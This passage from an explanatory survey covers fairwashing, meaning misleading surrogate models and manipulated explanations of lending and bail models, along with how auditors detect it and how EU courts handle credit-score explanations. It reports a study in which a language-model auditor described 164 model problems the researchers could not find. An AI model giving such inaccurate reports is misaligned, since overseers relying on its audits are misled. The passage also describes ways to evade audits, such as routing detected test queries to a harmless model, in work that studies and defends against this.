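The limit describes the worst case, and a readable surrogate may not be flexible enough to reach it. Aïvodji and colleagues tested this with two random forests. One used US census records to predict who earns more than $50,000, and the other used ProPublica's Florida data to predict who would reoffend. They looked for short rule lists that imitated each forest but had a smaller gap.

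On the census data, the forest had a gap of 13 points between men and women, while the best rule list had a gap of 5.8 points and a fidelity of 90.8%. On the Florida data, the gap between racial groups fell from 17 points to 8, but fidelity was only 74.8%. The census result is more worrying, because an auditor would have good reason to reject a surrogate that disagrees with the model on about a quarter of defendants.

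The rule lists also made the sensitive inputs look less important. Aïvodji and colleagues ran an auditing program that ranks inputs by their influence on a model. On the census data, gender ranked second in the forest model but last in its rule list. On the Florida data, race fell from fifth in the original model to thirteenth in the rule list.

They also tried to explain single decisions. For each of 2,634 women whom the census forest had rejected, they found a rule list that also rejected her and showed no gap between men and women among people similar to her. This was easy to achieve because each list only had to match the forest on one person. A rule that rejects everybody would do so, and would also treat men and women identically.

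Four of the same researchers ran a larger study, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*. It covered four data sets, four kinds of black box (a neural network and three models that combine many simpler ones) and three kinds of surrogate (logistic regressions, rule lists and decision trees). The researchers measured unfairness by the approval gap and by three comparisons of the model's accuracy for each group. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

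The last column of this table shows the fidelity of logistic regressions that were at least 50% less unfair than the black box. The figures hold for all four measures of unfairness.

| Data and prediction | Groups compared | Black boxes' approval gap | Surrogates' fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US census: high income | women and men | 16–17 points | above 92% |
| Portuguese bank: will buy a savings product | ages 30–60 and all others | 9–10 points | above 96% |
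| Florida defendants: will reoffend | black and white people | 24–28 points | above 81% |
| Taiwanese credit cards: will default | women and men | 2–3 points | above 90% |

These surrogates matched the black boxes almost as often as surrogates trained without regard to fairness. The limit of d ÷ p helps explain why. Halving a 17-point gap means moving it by 8.5 points, which requires the surrogate to disagree with the black box on only about 4% of cases, even when the groups are equal in size. Simple surrogates often disagree with a black box more than that anyway, so a provider could get a much smaller gap mostly by changing which people the surrogate is wrong about.

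The census and Florida results are the strongest evidence of the four, although on the Florida data the surrogates may have been wrong about nearly one defendant in five. The black boxes there were the researchers' own models, not the COMPAS formula. The credit-card models had a gap of only 2 or 3 points, so halving it hides very little. Fidelity of 96% on the bank data may be easy to reach if the black boxes predict that hardly anyone will buy. For the lender that refuses 2 applicants in 100, for example, the surrogate that approves everyone would show no gap, even if both refusals were in the same group.

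### New applicants and updated models

A surrogate model that a lender has tailored to one group of complainants might fail on other people, in which case an auditor could expose it by testing it on a second group. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* tested such surrogates on a held-out group and found combinations of fidelity and unfairness similar to those in the original group. Fidelity dropped considerably in only a fraction of cases, so most of the misleading surrogates would have passed the auditor's test. A lender could also keep using the same surrogate to justify its decisions about later applicants.

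Lenders also update their models, and an old explanation might stop matching the new decisions. The researchers tested this by checking how well a surrogate built for one black box matched three others. In one census example, they kept the surrogate's false-positive rates for men and women within 5 percentage points of each other. The surrogate had 95% fidelity to the neural network it imitated, and 94%, 95% and 93% to the other black boxes. In some other combinations, the surrogate did not match the other black boxes well.

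A surrogate that matches one model will often match another, because models that predict the same thing from the same data tend to agree. Suppose that a lender's new model agrees with its old one on 97% of applicants. A surrogate with 95% fidelity to the old model must then have at least 92% fidelity to the new one. This is true of honest and misleading surrogates alike, so readers can't infer a provider's motives from steady fidelity. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* concludes that neither fidelity nor changes in it are a reliable sign of a good explanation, although comparing fidelity between subgroups may catch some misleading explanations.

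### Reporting a range

The study suggests measuring how much the gap varies among surrogates that are about equally faithful. This means setting a minimum fidelity, such as 95%, and calculating the smallest and largest gap that any surrogate of a given type can have while meeting it. If the range for the lender were 18 to 22 points, a surrogate with 95% fidelity could not hide much of the lender's 20-point gap. If the range were 11 to 25 points, a provider could choose a surrogate that made the gap look much smaller or larger than it is, and a published gap of 11 points would reveal little about the lender's decisions.

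The researchers calculated these ranges for logistic regressions that imitated neural networks, at fidelities from 70% to 98%. The ranges were wider on the census data than on the Florida data, which fits the earlier finding that surrogates could look fair at higher fidelity on the census data.

The range is a better measure than fidelity alone because it shows directly how much discretion the provider has. However, a wide range only shows that fairwashing is possible, not that a provider has done it. Calculating the range also requires the decision model's outputs and each person's group, and anyone with both can calculate the model's own gap. The range is therefore most useful for deciding whether to accept surrogates as evidence of fairness at all. For example, a regulator could reject any type of surrogate with a wide range.

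Surrogates can vary in fairness even if nobody selects them for it. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji, 2026) compared thousands of near-equivalent copies of neural networks that make predictions from US census data. Nearly all the copies matched the originals on more than 85% of cases. Measures of fairness between black and white people still varied noticeably from copy to copy for models that predicted income and employment, though they varied little for a model that predicted whether people had moved house. The copies were neural networks rather than readable rules, but the result suggests that a provider who trains several surrogates in good faith may find that some look fairer than others.

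### Misplaced trust

If a surrogate matched the decision model on every case, d would be zero, so its approval gap on those cases would be correct. The reasons it gave could still be false. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) proves this with a decision model and a surrogate that use different inputs whose values are always equal. This is an extreme version of the earlier example, in which a rule about income imitated a lender that decided by postcode.

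Lakkaraju and Bastani also tested whether such explanations change people's minds. They recruited 47 US law students who knew at least something about bail decisions, and asked which of 37 facts about a defendant a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most wanted the model to use previous time in jail and previous failures to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the other two.

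In the main test, 41 of the students each saw either this model or one of three explanations of it, then said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Fidelity | Would trust the model |
|---|---|---|
| The real model | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation with race, gender, jail and court record | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation with none of these four inputs | 97.3% | 70% |
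| Explanation with jail and court record only | 98.2% | 88% |

All the explanations had similar fidelity, so differences in fidelity can't account for the change in trust. The reasons students gave were also mostly about whether race and gender appeared. A warning that the explanations showed correlations rather than causes did not prevent the effect.

Only about ten students saw each version, so one answer could move a percentage by roughly ten points. The difference between 70% and 88% may be due to chance, but the difference between 10% and 70% probably isn't. The students also answered a hypothetical question without seeing how the model had treated any defendants, and a defence lawyer with a client in jail might check more carefully than they did.

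The study does show that people may think a decision is fair because its explanation doesn't mention race. Even a faithful explanation that left out race would be poor evidence of fairness, as the admissions program at St George's showed.

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave the remaining six students a tool for exploring different explanations of the same model. Users could ask, for example, how the model treats defendants of different races. Only one of the six trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result supports letting recipients ask their own questions. If the provider ran the tool, recipients would still depend on the provider for honest answers.

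### Evidence from real providers

Researchers ran all these experiments in laboratories, with models and explanations they had built. There appears to be no documented case of a real provider knowingly presenting a surrogate that was fairer than its decision model. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because successful fairwashing would leave no complaint to investigate. But it may be uncommon in this exact form, since most of the experiments concern global surrogates and most explanations that providers can offer are local. Hinns and colleagues note that local methods that rely on artificial cases, such as LIME and SHAP, can also miss bias that affects real people.

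Explanations from real providers can leave out important information. For *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018), Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought Facebook advertisements aimed at volunteers and compared their own targeting choices with the explanations the volunteers received. Facebook's explanations named at most one attribute, apparently the most common, no matter how many the researchers had used. The researchers warned that advertisers could exploit this to hide discriminatory targeting, but did not find any who had.

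Explanations still had gaps after the European Union began to require meaningful information about why people see an advertisement. Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues (2026), in *A Year Under the DSA*, ran the same searches on YouTube from four user profiles and found 11 advertisements that all four received. YouTube listed search terms as a reason only for the profile that had both personalisation and search history switched on. For the other three, it listed only the time of day and their general location. The study concerns missing reasons rather than unfair treatment, so it isn't evidence of fairwashing.

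The closest case in lending is a 2025 settlement. In its *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleges that the student lender Earnest used a model that considered the average loan default rate at an applicant's college, and that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised. The office also alleges that Earnest's refusal notices were sometimes wrong, because employees who refused an application by hand had to choose reasons from a menu that at various times lacked some of the educational inputs the models used. If the real reason was missing, they chose another one.

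If these allegations are true, an applicant who was denied a loan partly because of her college could have received a letter with a different reason. This would have hidden a possible source of discrimination from her, much as fairwashing does. But the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office does not allege that Earnest used a surrogate or designed the menu to conceal anything. Earnest denied all the allegations and paid $2.5 million to settle them.

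The settlement also requires Earnest to test its lending models for discrimination every year and to keep each application's inputs, the model's prediction and the final decision. A regulator with information about applicants' race could use those records to calculate the approval gap directly.

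## What an outside auditor can check

How much an outsider can establish about a lender depends mainly on what they can access. Few have the kind of records that Earnest must now keep. A refused applicant has one letter, an advocacy group may collect a few hundred, a researcher may be able to submit test applications, and a regulator can sometimes demand the model itself.

### A single explanation

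Le Merrer and Trédan (2019), in *The Bouncer Problem*, compare the provider to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away for the colour of their skin and blames their white shoes. Someone he turns away can see that she is wearing white shoes, but not whether he refuses everyone who wears them, as his explanation requires.

They turn the comparison into a proof. Suppose a lender's model uses some inputs that the lender can admit to, such as debt, and others that it wants to hide, such as age. It can answer a refused applicant in three steps:

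1. It runs the real model, which refuses her.
2. It finds a second model that uses only the admissible inputs and also refuses her.
3. It explains the second model accurately and sends her that explanation.

The second step always succeeds because the two models only have to give the same decision for one person. Half of all possible yes-or-no models that use only the admissible inputs meet that condition. If the real model is a decision tree, the lender can remove every test of a hidden input and keep the branch that the applicant took. For example, if the tree refuses people who are at least 60 and in debt, removing the age test for a 62-year-old in debt leaves "refuse people in debt".

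An honest lender that refuses everyone in debt would send her the same letter, so she can't tell from the letter alone which of the two lenders sent it.

### Pooled letters and decisions

An auditor can expose the deception by comparing decisions about different applicants. If a 49-year-old with the same debts gets a loan, debt can't be the whole reason for the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan call two applicants an incoherent pair if they match on every admissible input but get different decisions. They prove that a model has such a pair if and only if it uses a hidden input. Testing every possible applicant would therefore show whether it uses one, but there are far too many to test.

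To see how quickly a smaller search might succeed, Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 neural networks on the German Credit data and treated four of the 24 inputs as hidden: employment, age, foreign status, and a combined input for sex and marital status. Swapping all four between real profiles changed the decision in 4.25% of cases. At that rate, testing 107 independent pairs would give a 99% chance of finding at least one contradiction, though Le Merrer and Trédan put the number at 160. For sex and marital status alone, where swaps changed only 0.27% of decisions, they put it at 2,555.

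Stronger discrimination is easier to find. Suppose a lender secretly penalises applicants from group B, so that it approves 60% of a set of applications when they come from group A and 40% when the same applications come from group B. If it never favours group B, 20% of the pairs will be incoherent, and an auditor who tests 21 pairs has a 99% chance of finding at least one.

These numbers are small for a program that can query the model freely. But a refused applicant can't change their age and reapply, and people who pool their letters will seldom match on every admissible input. Providers can also block repeated queries. Even a matching pair proves little if the model uses an input unknown to outsiders, because the two people may differ on it. The test also detects only direct use of a hidden input, so it would miss a model that uses postcode as a proxy for ethnicity.

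Whether one applicant's letter can contradict another's also depends on the type of explanation. The rule "we refuse everyone in debt" is false if the lender approved even one applicant in debt. A counterfactual such as "we would have approved you with an income of £45,000" is false if the lender refused an otherwise identical applicant with that income. A SHAP attribution of −0.15 for income doesn't imply a particular decision for any other applicant, so a second letter can't refute it in this way.

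LIME's explanations are meant to hold for similar applicants. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies an auditor who collects many people's decisions and local explanations like these. The auditor treats each explanation as a simple rule that applies within a region around one person, and checks it against the decisions of everyone else in that region. This works only if the region contains enough people.

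Suppose each region covers a fifth of applicants on every input, and the inputs are independent. With three inputs, a region contains 8 applicants in 1,000. With ten, it contains about one in 10 million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that an auditor needs more cases as the regions shrink, and conclude that groups of users cannot audit local explanations of typical models with many inputs. Larger regions would make an audit possible, but passing it would show only that the explanations match nearby decisions. Hinns and colleagues proved that letters alone also can't reveal cherry-picking if the provider could have used any procedure.

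### Comparing a surrogate's errors between groups

Pooled decisions are more useful for checking a global surrogate, which gives an answer for every applicant. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shahin Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) proposed comparing the surrogate's errors between groups. The auditor must be able to run the surrogate and know each complainant's data, group and decision, but doesn't need access to the decision model.

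For example, the two surrogates below both model the lender with the 20-point approval gap, and both have 95% fidelity. The first makes its errors at random, while the second, from the earlier example, halves the gap.

| Surrogate | Group | Share of the lender's approvals that it approves | Share of the lender's refusals that it approves | Surrogate's approval gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors | A | 95% | 5% | 18 points |
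| | B | 95% | 5% | |
| Fairwashed | A | 92% | 0% | 10 points |
| | B | 100% | 8% | |

The first surrogate treats the groups alike, while the second makes errors only against group A and only in favour of group B. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues combine such differences into one score, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two groups' error rates are identical. The auditor reports fairwashing if the score exceeds a threshold.

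The threshold can't simply be a gap that is smaller than the lender's. If a surrogate's error rates are the same in both groups, its gap is

surrogate's gap = lender's gap × (share of approvals it approves − share of refusals it approves)

The first surrogate therefore shows a gap of 20 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 18 points. Shahin Shamsabadi and colleagues use this relationship to prove that an imperfect surrogate with equal error rates always understates an unfair model's gap, even if nobody intends it to. Because some understatement is unavoidable, innocent and deliberate cases are harder to tell apart, but the proof does not show that detection must fail.

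In their experiments, the score generally rose as fairwashing became more severe. On the Florida data, when decision trees imitated a random forest, halving the trees' approval gap quadrupled the score. On the Portuguese bank data, the score for the same combination of models averaged 0.048 with slight fairwashing and 0.054 with severe fairwashing, a difference smaller than the typical variation between repeated runs.

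They also tested a provider that knows about the detector and tries to evade it. For one black box with a gap of 21.4 points on the Florida data, such a provider could produce a surrogate with no gap and a score below 0.2. When the score had to stay below 0.1, the smallest gap the provider could achieve was 10.7 points. But logistic regressions that imitated the same type of black box had an average score of 0.101 with only slight fairwashing, so an auditor using the stricter threshold would also accuse many nearly honest providers.

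The study reports scores rather than rates of false alarms and missed cases, but this overlap suggests the test would make many errors on some data. The auditor can already calculate the lender's real gap, so the score adds only evidence about whether the provider manipulated the explanation.

### Queries to the decision model

An auditor who can submit test applications can check the decisions directly. For applicant 10, the high earner from Northside, the auditor could submit the application twice, changing only the district. The lender's model would refuse the first version and approve the second, which would show that her district affected the decision.

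Bordt and colleagues argue that the auditor, rather than the provider, should always design the tests. An auditor with query access could check whether the provider's explanations are consistent with the model, but she could also choose her own test applicants and measure differences between groups directly. Bordt and colleagues therefore write that "once we have querying access, the explanations are useless." They leave open which legal questions queries alone can answer.

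An auditor who tests a model by changing its inputs has to choose which ones to change. If an application has 20 yes-or-no inputs, there are 20 ways to change one of them, 190 ways to change two and 1,140 ways to change three. An explanation that names postcode gives her a place to start, and Bordt and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations can, at best, identify some of the factors behind a decision. She can easily check any input the provider names, but she may neglect those it leaves out, which are the ones a dishonest provider would least want her to test.

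An auditor can avoid relying on the provider's explanations by producing her own, running LIME or SHAP through the query interface. But both methods submit many artificial cases, and a provider can learn to recognise them. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2022) describes an attack, devised by other researchers, that combines three models. A detector guesses whether each query is a real person or an artificial case, and the system sends the cases it judges real to a biased model and the rest to a harmless one. The auditor's explanations then mostly describe the harmless model.

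Carmichael and Scheirer's defence uses realistic cases that the auditor has collected, along with the model's decisions on them. It compares the model's decision on each artificial case with its decisions on the most similar realistic ones. If the model approves the artificial case but refuses nearly all its realistic neighbours, the approval is suspicious. An excess of suspicious decisions suggests an attack, and flagging them individually lets the auditor correct the explanation. In tests on several real data sets, the method detected the attack against both LIME and SHAP and exposed the inputs that the attacker had tried to hide.

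The defence works only if the provider's model treats the auditor's realistic cases as real. If the provider can identify the auditor, for example by her account, it can send all her queries to the harmless model, and even her realistic cases will be misleading. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves, within its model of an audit, that manipulation is undetectable if all the evidence comes from a single source that the provider controls. It proposes adding a second, trusted source. In lending, this could be a sample of decisions that real applicants received, which the auditor could compare with the answers to her own queries.

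### A language model as the auditor

A blinded test from November 2026 shows how much an auditor can learn by querying a model that isn't designed to deceive. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependence on care. They made three flawed copies of each, giving 32 models in total. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited every model three times. It could write code to query the model, but it couldn't see the model's internal workings and wasn't told which models were flawed.

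The researchers wrote each flaw into the model's log-odds, a scale on which adding 1 raises a 20% risk to about 40%. Some copies underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients by 1 unit. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the rest had a sudden step of 1 unit at an arbitrary value, such as a particular age. For comparison, Liu and Yang wrote an ordinary program to search for these three kinds of flaw.

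| Planted flaw | Language model's audits that found it | Flawed models on which the program found it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk too low for a subgroup | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Reversed risk factor | 21 of 24 | 8 of 8 |
| Sudden step | 24 of 24 | 8 of 8 |

The language model missed only one planted flaw, the smallest of the reversals, and missed it in all three audits. When it found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 cases.

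The language model also reported many problems that were false or trivial. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of the reported problems, and 655 of these (60%) failed the test they had set in advance. For subgroups and steps, that test required an average effect of at least 0.25 units. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, typically a step of about 0.15 units, which would raise a 20% risk to about 22.5%. But 164 reports (15% of those checked) described something the researchers could not find in the model at all. The language model reported at least one problem in 21 of the 24 audits of models without planted flaws.

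In each audit, the language model also produced a surrogate. These surrogates matched the models' outputs with an average R² of 0.976, compared with 0.959 for simpler ones that an analyst had specified. However, the language model's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, compared with 42 for the analyst's. They are useful for checking a model by computer, but a patient or loan applicant could hardly read one.

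This is good evidence that an auditor can direct her own search without the provider's explanations. It also supports Bordt and colleagues, because Liu and Yang could check most of the reported problems by querying the model again. But the conditions were favourable, since the instructions named the three kinds of problem, the planted flaws were large, and the models returned precise scores instead of approvals and refusals. A lender that limited queries or gave auditors special answers would be harder to audit.

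Liu and Yang also gave the language model the internal weights of two of the neural networks. This barely improved its surrogates, whose average R² was 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them.

### Access to the model, data and code

Full access is more useful for finding out what the provider did than for describing what the model computes. Bordt and colleagues consider an auditor who can inspect the decision model, its training data and all the source code. She can check whether the provider's version of LIME or SHAP is standard and has sensible settings. She may also find any code that detects artificial cases and gives them different answers. She can also retrain the model with other settings and see how much the explanations change.

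An auditor with full access to the system still can't prove that the provider should have chosen a different explanation or model when several are equally defensible. Bordt and colleagues add that examining a system built by a large team takes a great deal of staff time and may be impossible in practice. They therefore recommend that even an auditor with full access test the decisions and ignore the provider's explanations.

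Providers often resist this much disclosure, although courts can sometimes examine secret material in private. The lender may also show the auditor one model and use another, or replace the model after the audit.

### Proofs about a secret model

Cryptography can deal with part of this problem without revealing the model. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-stage system that lets a bank prove to a customer that it computed her explanation correctly from a particular secret model.

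First, the bank publishes a commitment to its model's weights. Nobody can read the weights from the commitment, and the bank can't later claim that it contained different ones. The model's general structure is public. The bank can publish the settings of its explanation method or commit to them too.

Then, for each application, the bank sends the customer a decision, a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof. This kind of proof convinces her that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. It covers each step of LIME:

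- The bank generated the altered copies of her application properly. The random numbers depend on one value that the bank fixed in advance and another that the customer supplies, so the bank can't keep rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient result.
- The committed model produced the output for every copy.
- The bank gave each copy the correct weight for its distance from her application.
- The linear model in the explanation is very close to the best fit. Proving this is cheaper than repeating the whole search for the best fit.

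For small neural networks and 300 altered copies, the bank needed at most about 1.5 minutes to generate a proof on a server with 64 processors. The proof took up about 13 kilobytes, and the customer could check it in 0.12 seconds. A variant that first finds the nearest case with the opposite decision and explains the model there took 4.85 minutes. These times seem acceptable for loan applications, but the networks had only two layers of 16 units each, and the random forests had five or six trees. The experiments do not show how much time or computation a proof would need for a much larger model.

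The proof prevents the bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, as in the bouncer problem. It also prevents the bank from changing the model between customers, as long as the customers all check against the same published commitment. The bank could still refuse an application by hand for some other reason, which a proof about the model's output would not cover.

A correctly computed explanation can also be a poor one. LIME's advice to the applicant with three credit accounts, for example, depended on the width of the neighbourhood. A bank could commit to whichever width it preferred and still prove that it had computed the explanation correctly. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge the more serious problem that a bank could train the committed model to make biased decisions while producing innocent-looking explanations, and every proof would still be valid. Preventing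 this would require a further proof of how the bank trained the model. They present their system as one of several safeguards, alongside explanations that are faithful and resist manipulation.

The same tools can also prove more direct claims. Yadav and colleagues cite earlier work that uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify the fairness and accuracy of confidential models. A lender could prove what its committed model would output if applicant 10 lived in Southside. She would learn that the model rejected her because of her postcode, and the lender would not have to reveal the model or choose an explanation method.

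## Trade secrets and the right to an explanation in European law

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, a lender that refuses people automatically must explain how it decided, though it need not provide cryptographic proofs. If the lender considers part of the explanation a trade secret, it must show that part to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. The EU's Court of Justice explained both duties in two cases about credit scores, and German and Austrian courts are still working out who can rely on them.

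### Two articles of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR generally bars organisations from making decisions about people by automated means alone if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Organisations may still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. When organisations rely on a contract or on consent, they must at least let the person ask for a human to intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision.

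Under Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR, someone subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with the significance and expected consequences of the processing. Lawyers long disputed whether this includes an explanation of the individual decision, because the right to an explanation appears only in the GDPR's preamble, which guides interpretation but isn't binding by itself.

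The right to information under Article 15(1)(h) depends on the decision being solely automated. If a loan officer sees an applicant's score, reads the rest of her file and decides for himself, the article does not guarantee her any account of the model that produced the score. She can still ask for the personal data that the lender holds about her.

### When a score is the decision

Credit bureaus sell scores to companies, which then decide whether to offer someone a contract. In *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only when it hurts"), Hubrig (2026) describes how banks referred people with poor scores to SCHUFA, Germany's dominant credit bureau, which replied that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

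PayTechLaw's *ECJ on data processing practices of credit agencies* reports that a court in Wiesbaden referred the problem to the Court of Justice. The Court ruled on 7 December 2023, in case C-634/21, that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, has since restated the test, which requires that the score strongly guide what the other company does and thereby significantly affect the person.

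For example, the bureau's score is decisive if a bank refuses everybody who scores below 90%, but probably not if the bank treats the score as one item among several and regularly lends to people with poor scores. According to PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions*, the Court of Justice did not presume that scores generally determine banks' lending. It left that question to national courts, and two years later the German courts were divided.

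The ruling also changed who has to provide the explanation. If the score is decisive, the applicant can now ask the credit bureau, which has the model, instead of relying on a surrogate model that a lender could build from the scores it buys.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The Court of Justice decided its other case, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), on 27 February 2025. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer identified as CK. The operator relied on an automated assessment by a credit bureau, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had rated her creditworthiness as insufficient.

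CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the bureau to explain its logic. The bureau went to court, claiming that a trade secret entitled it not to tell her any more. It had already told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019, Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this did not let her understand how the bureau had arrived at her score. The ruling became final, but the bureau gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, nonetheless decided that the bureau had done enough.

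CK sued again. The Vienna court that heard her case asked an expert what the bureau would have to disclose, and he listed four things as a minimum:

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value, such as a range of ages that all earn the same number of points

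He also wanted the bureau to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The SAFE Finance Blog calls disclosing the formula a "global explanation", because it would describe how the model turns anyone's data into a score.

The Vienna court had particular reason to want a way to check the information CK had received. That information, which included a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the profiling behind the refusal had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court warned that if people could not verify such information, any organisation could give them false information and the right would be worthless.

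### "Procedure and principles actually applied"

The Court of Justice held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of the mechanism and result of an automated decision. Its main argument was that the explanation is meant to let people contest the decision under Article 22, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for it. The organisation must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, so that she can understand which of her data it used.

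This standard differs from the expert's in two ways. The bureau does not necessarily have to disclose its full algorithm, and disclosing it would not be enough. The Court of Justice held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. A lender that uses a neural network therefore can't meet its duty by sending applicants the weights. The judgment also rules out complexity as an excuse for not explaining the decision.

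The exclusion concerns complex formulas, so a very simple model, such as the rule "we refuse people whose debts exceed half their income", could presumably serve as its own explanation.

The Court of Justice also said that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court "could" find it a sufficient explanation to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter and colleagues had proposed eight years earlier with the GDPR in mind. However, the Court offered this as an option for the national court and did not specify which changes the bureau should describe. In the earlier example of the 30-year-old applicant with five counterfactuals, the provider could mention income, job and age but leave out gender.

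Such a letter would also be open to challenge under another part of the judgment. If the provider's model used gender and the letter didn't reveal this, the applicant could not understand which of her data the provider had used. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), describes the duty more broadly, adding "how they have been used", but it is not binding. To be safe, a provider would list all the personal data the model used and then give counterfactuals, rather than rely on a single counterfactual to show both which data were used and how.

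### Who decides what is secret

Austria's data protection law, as a rule, denied people access to their personal data whenever access would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow this, because courts must weigh access against secrecy case by case, and a country can't fix the result in advance.

An organisation that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must now give the allegedly secret information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court weighs the applicant's interests against the organisation's and decides how much the applicant may see. It could let CK learn which factors had lowered her score and roughly how much each had mattered, but withhold the exact formula. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted.

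EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and has been subject to reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring formula can easily meet that definition, but meeting it no longer settles whether an organisation can refuse to explain a decision. The GDPR's preamble acknowledges trade secrets but adds that they should not lead to "a refusal to provide all information". Officials at data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy, so an organisation can show them a formula without making it public.

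This was a considerable shift for Germany. In 2014, under an older data protection law, the Federal Court of Justice had treated SCHUFA's score formula, the weights of its elements and the way SCHUFA formed comparison groups as business secrets that outweighed people's interest in transparency (Blasek, 2025).

Under the new procedure, if a lender explains its decision model with a surrogate and cites secrecy as its reason for not describing the real model, a judge may see the information withheld from the applicant and can have an expert compare the model with the surrogate. But the Court of Justice asked authorities and courts to balance interests, and did not expressly tell them to test whether the explanation was true. Nor did it give CK a general right to verify the explanation herself. This review also requires somebody to bring a case first, which CK had to do more than once.

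### The German cases against SCHUFA

The Wiesbaden court that had referred the first case applied the new standard on 19 November 2025. SCHUFA had given a consumer a score of 85.96%, and a lender then rejected her loan application. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the court found SCHUFA's generic explanations inadequate and required the data protection authority to make SCHUFA explain the specific factors and weights behind that score.

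Four other cases reached Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH). In 2023, SCHUFA had sent each claimant a letter with a table of the scores it had passed to companies over the previous year. *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes one claimant whose "base score", which SCHUFA calculates for consumers themselves, was 20.22%. The table also gave his probability of meeting his obligations, which varied from 2.13% to 22.43% across enquiries from a single bank, and the letter did not explain why.

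The letters also gave a risk rating for each type of data. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) lists the types: general data (such as age and gender), past defaults, recent credit applications, the amount of credit in use, the length of the credit history and, in some circumstances, address data. The parties disputed how much each type contributed. That dispute matters to someone in applicant 10's position, because a list showing that the bureau may use addresses doesn't reveal whether hers led to the refusal.

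The Higher Regional Court in Dresden ordered SCHUFA to disclose more, including the weights. On 21 October 2026, in I ZR 227/25 and three parallel cases, the BGH set those orders aside and sent the cases back to Dresden.

SCHUFA has to explain a score only if the score was decisive for something with significant effects, such as a company's refusal of a contract. According to Rijo, the BGH questioned whether the right to an explanation covers the base score, since no company receives it.

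The claimant has to prove that the score was decisive, but she rarely knows how the bank reached its decision. The BGH therefore accepted a presumption that makes this easier to prove. If SCHUFA sent a company her score and the company refused her soon afterwards, courts will assume that the score was the reason. Hubrig says that the burden of proof then moves to the other side. The BGH named six higher regional courts that had demanded too much of consumers.

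When a score was decisive, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed those ratings against one another. It can't refuse merely by calling its method a business secret. According to *SCHUFA-Urteil* (Nicolas, 2026), the 2023 letters would not be enough in such a case, but the BGH left it to the Dresden court to decide how detailed the explanation must be. The claimants may also rewrite requests that the BGH considered too vague.

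Both sides can therefore claim a victory, as SCHUFA has done. Hubrig objects that the BGH has reduced a right to understand automated scoring to a tool for repairing damage, because a person can look into the calculation only after losing the loan or the flat. This is a fair description of the result, and a serious disadvantage for anyone who wants to find a fault before it harms them. But the BGH's reading follows closely from the link between Articles 15(1)(h) and 22. People can still obtain and correct the personal data behind a score before any refusal, although correct data don't guarantee a sound calculation.

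### The Austrian decision of June 2026

Austria's Verwaltungsgerichtshof had taken the same position on 11 June 2026. In 2019, a mail-order company looked up a man's credit rating, and in April 2021 he asked a credit bureau for information about his data. The company's system could automatically refuse to let customers with bad ratings pay by invoice or in instalments. The data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the score, and a lower court upheld the order because it thought the possibility of an automatic refusal was enough.

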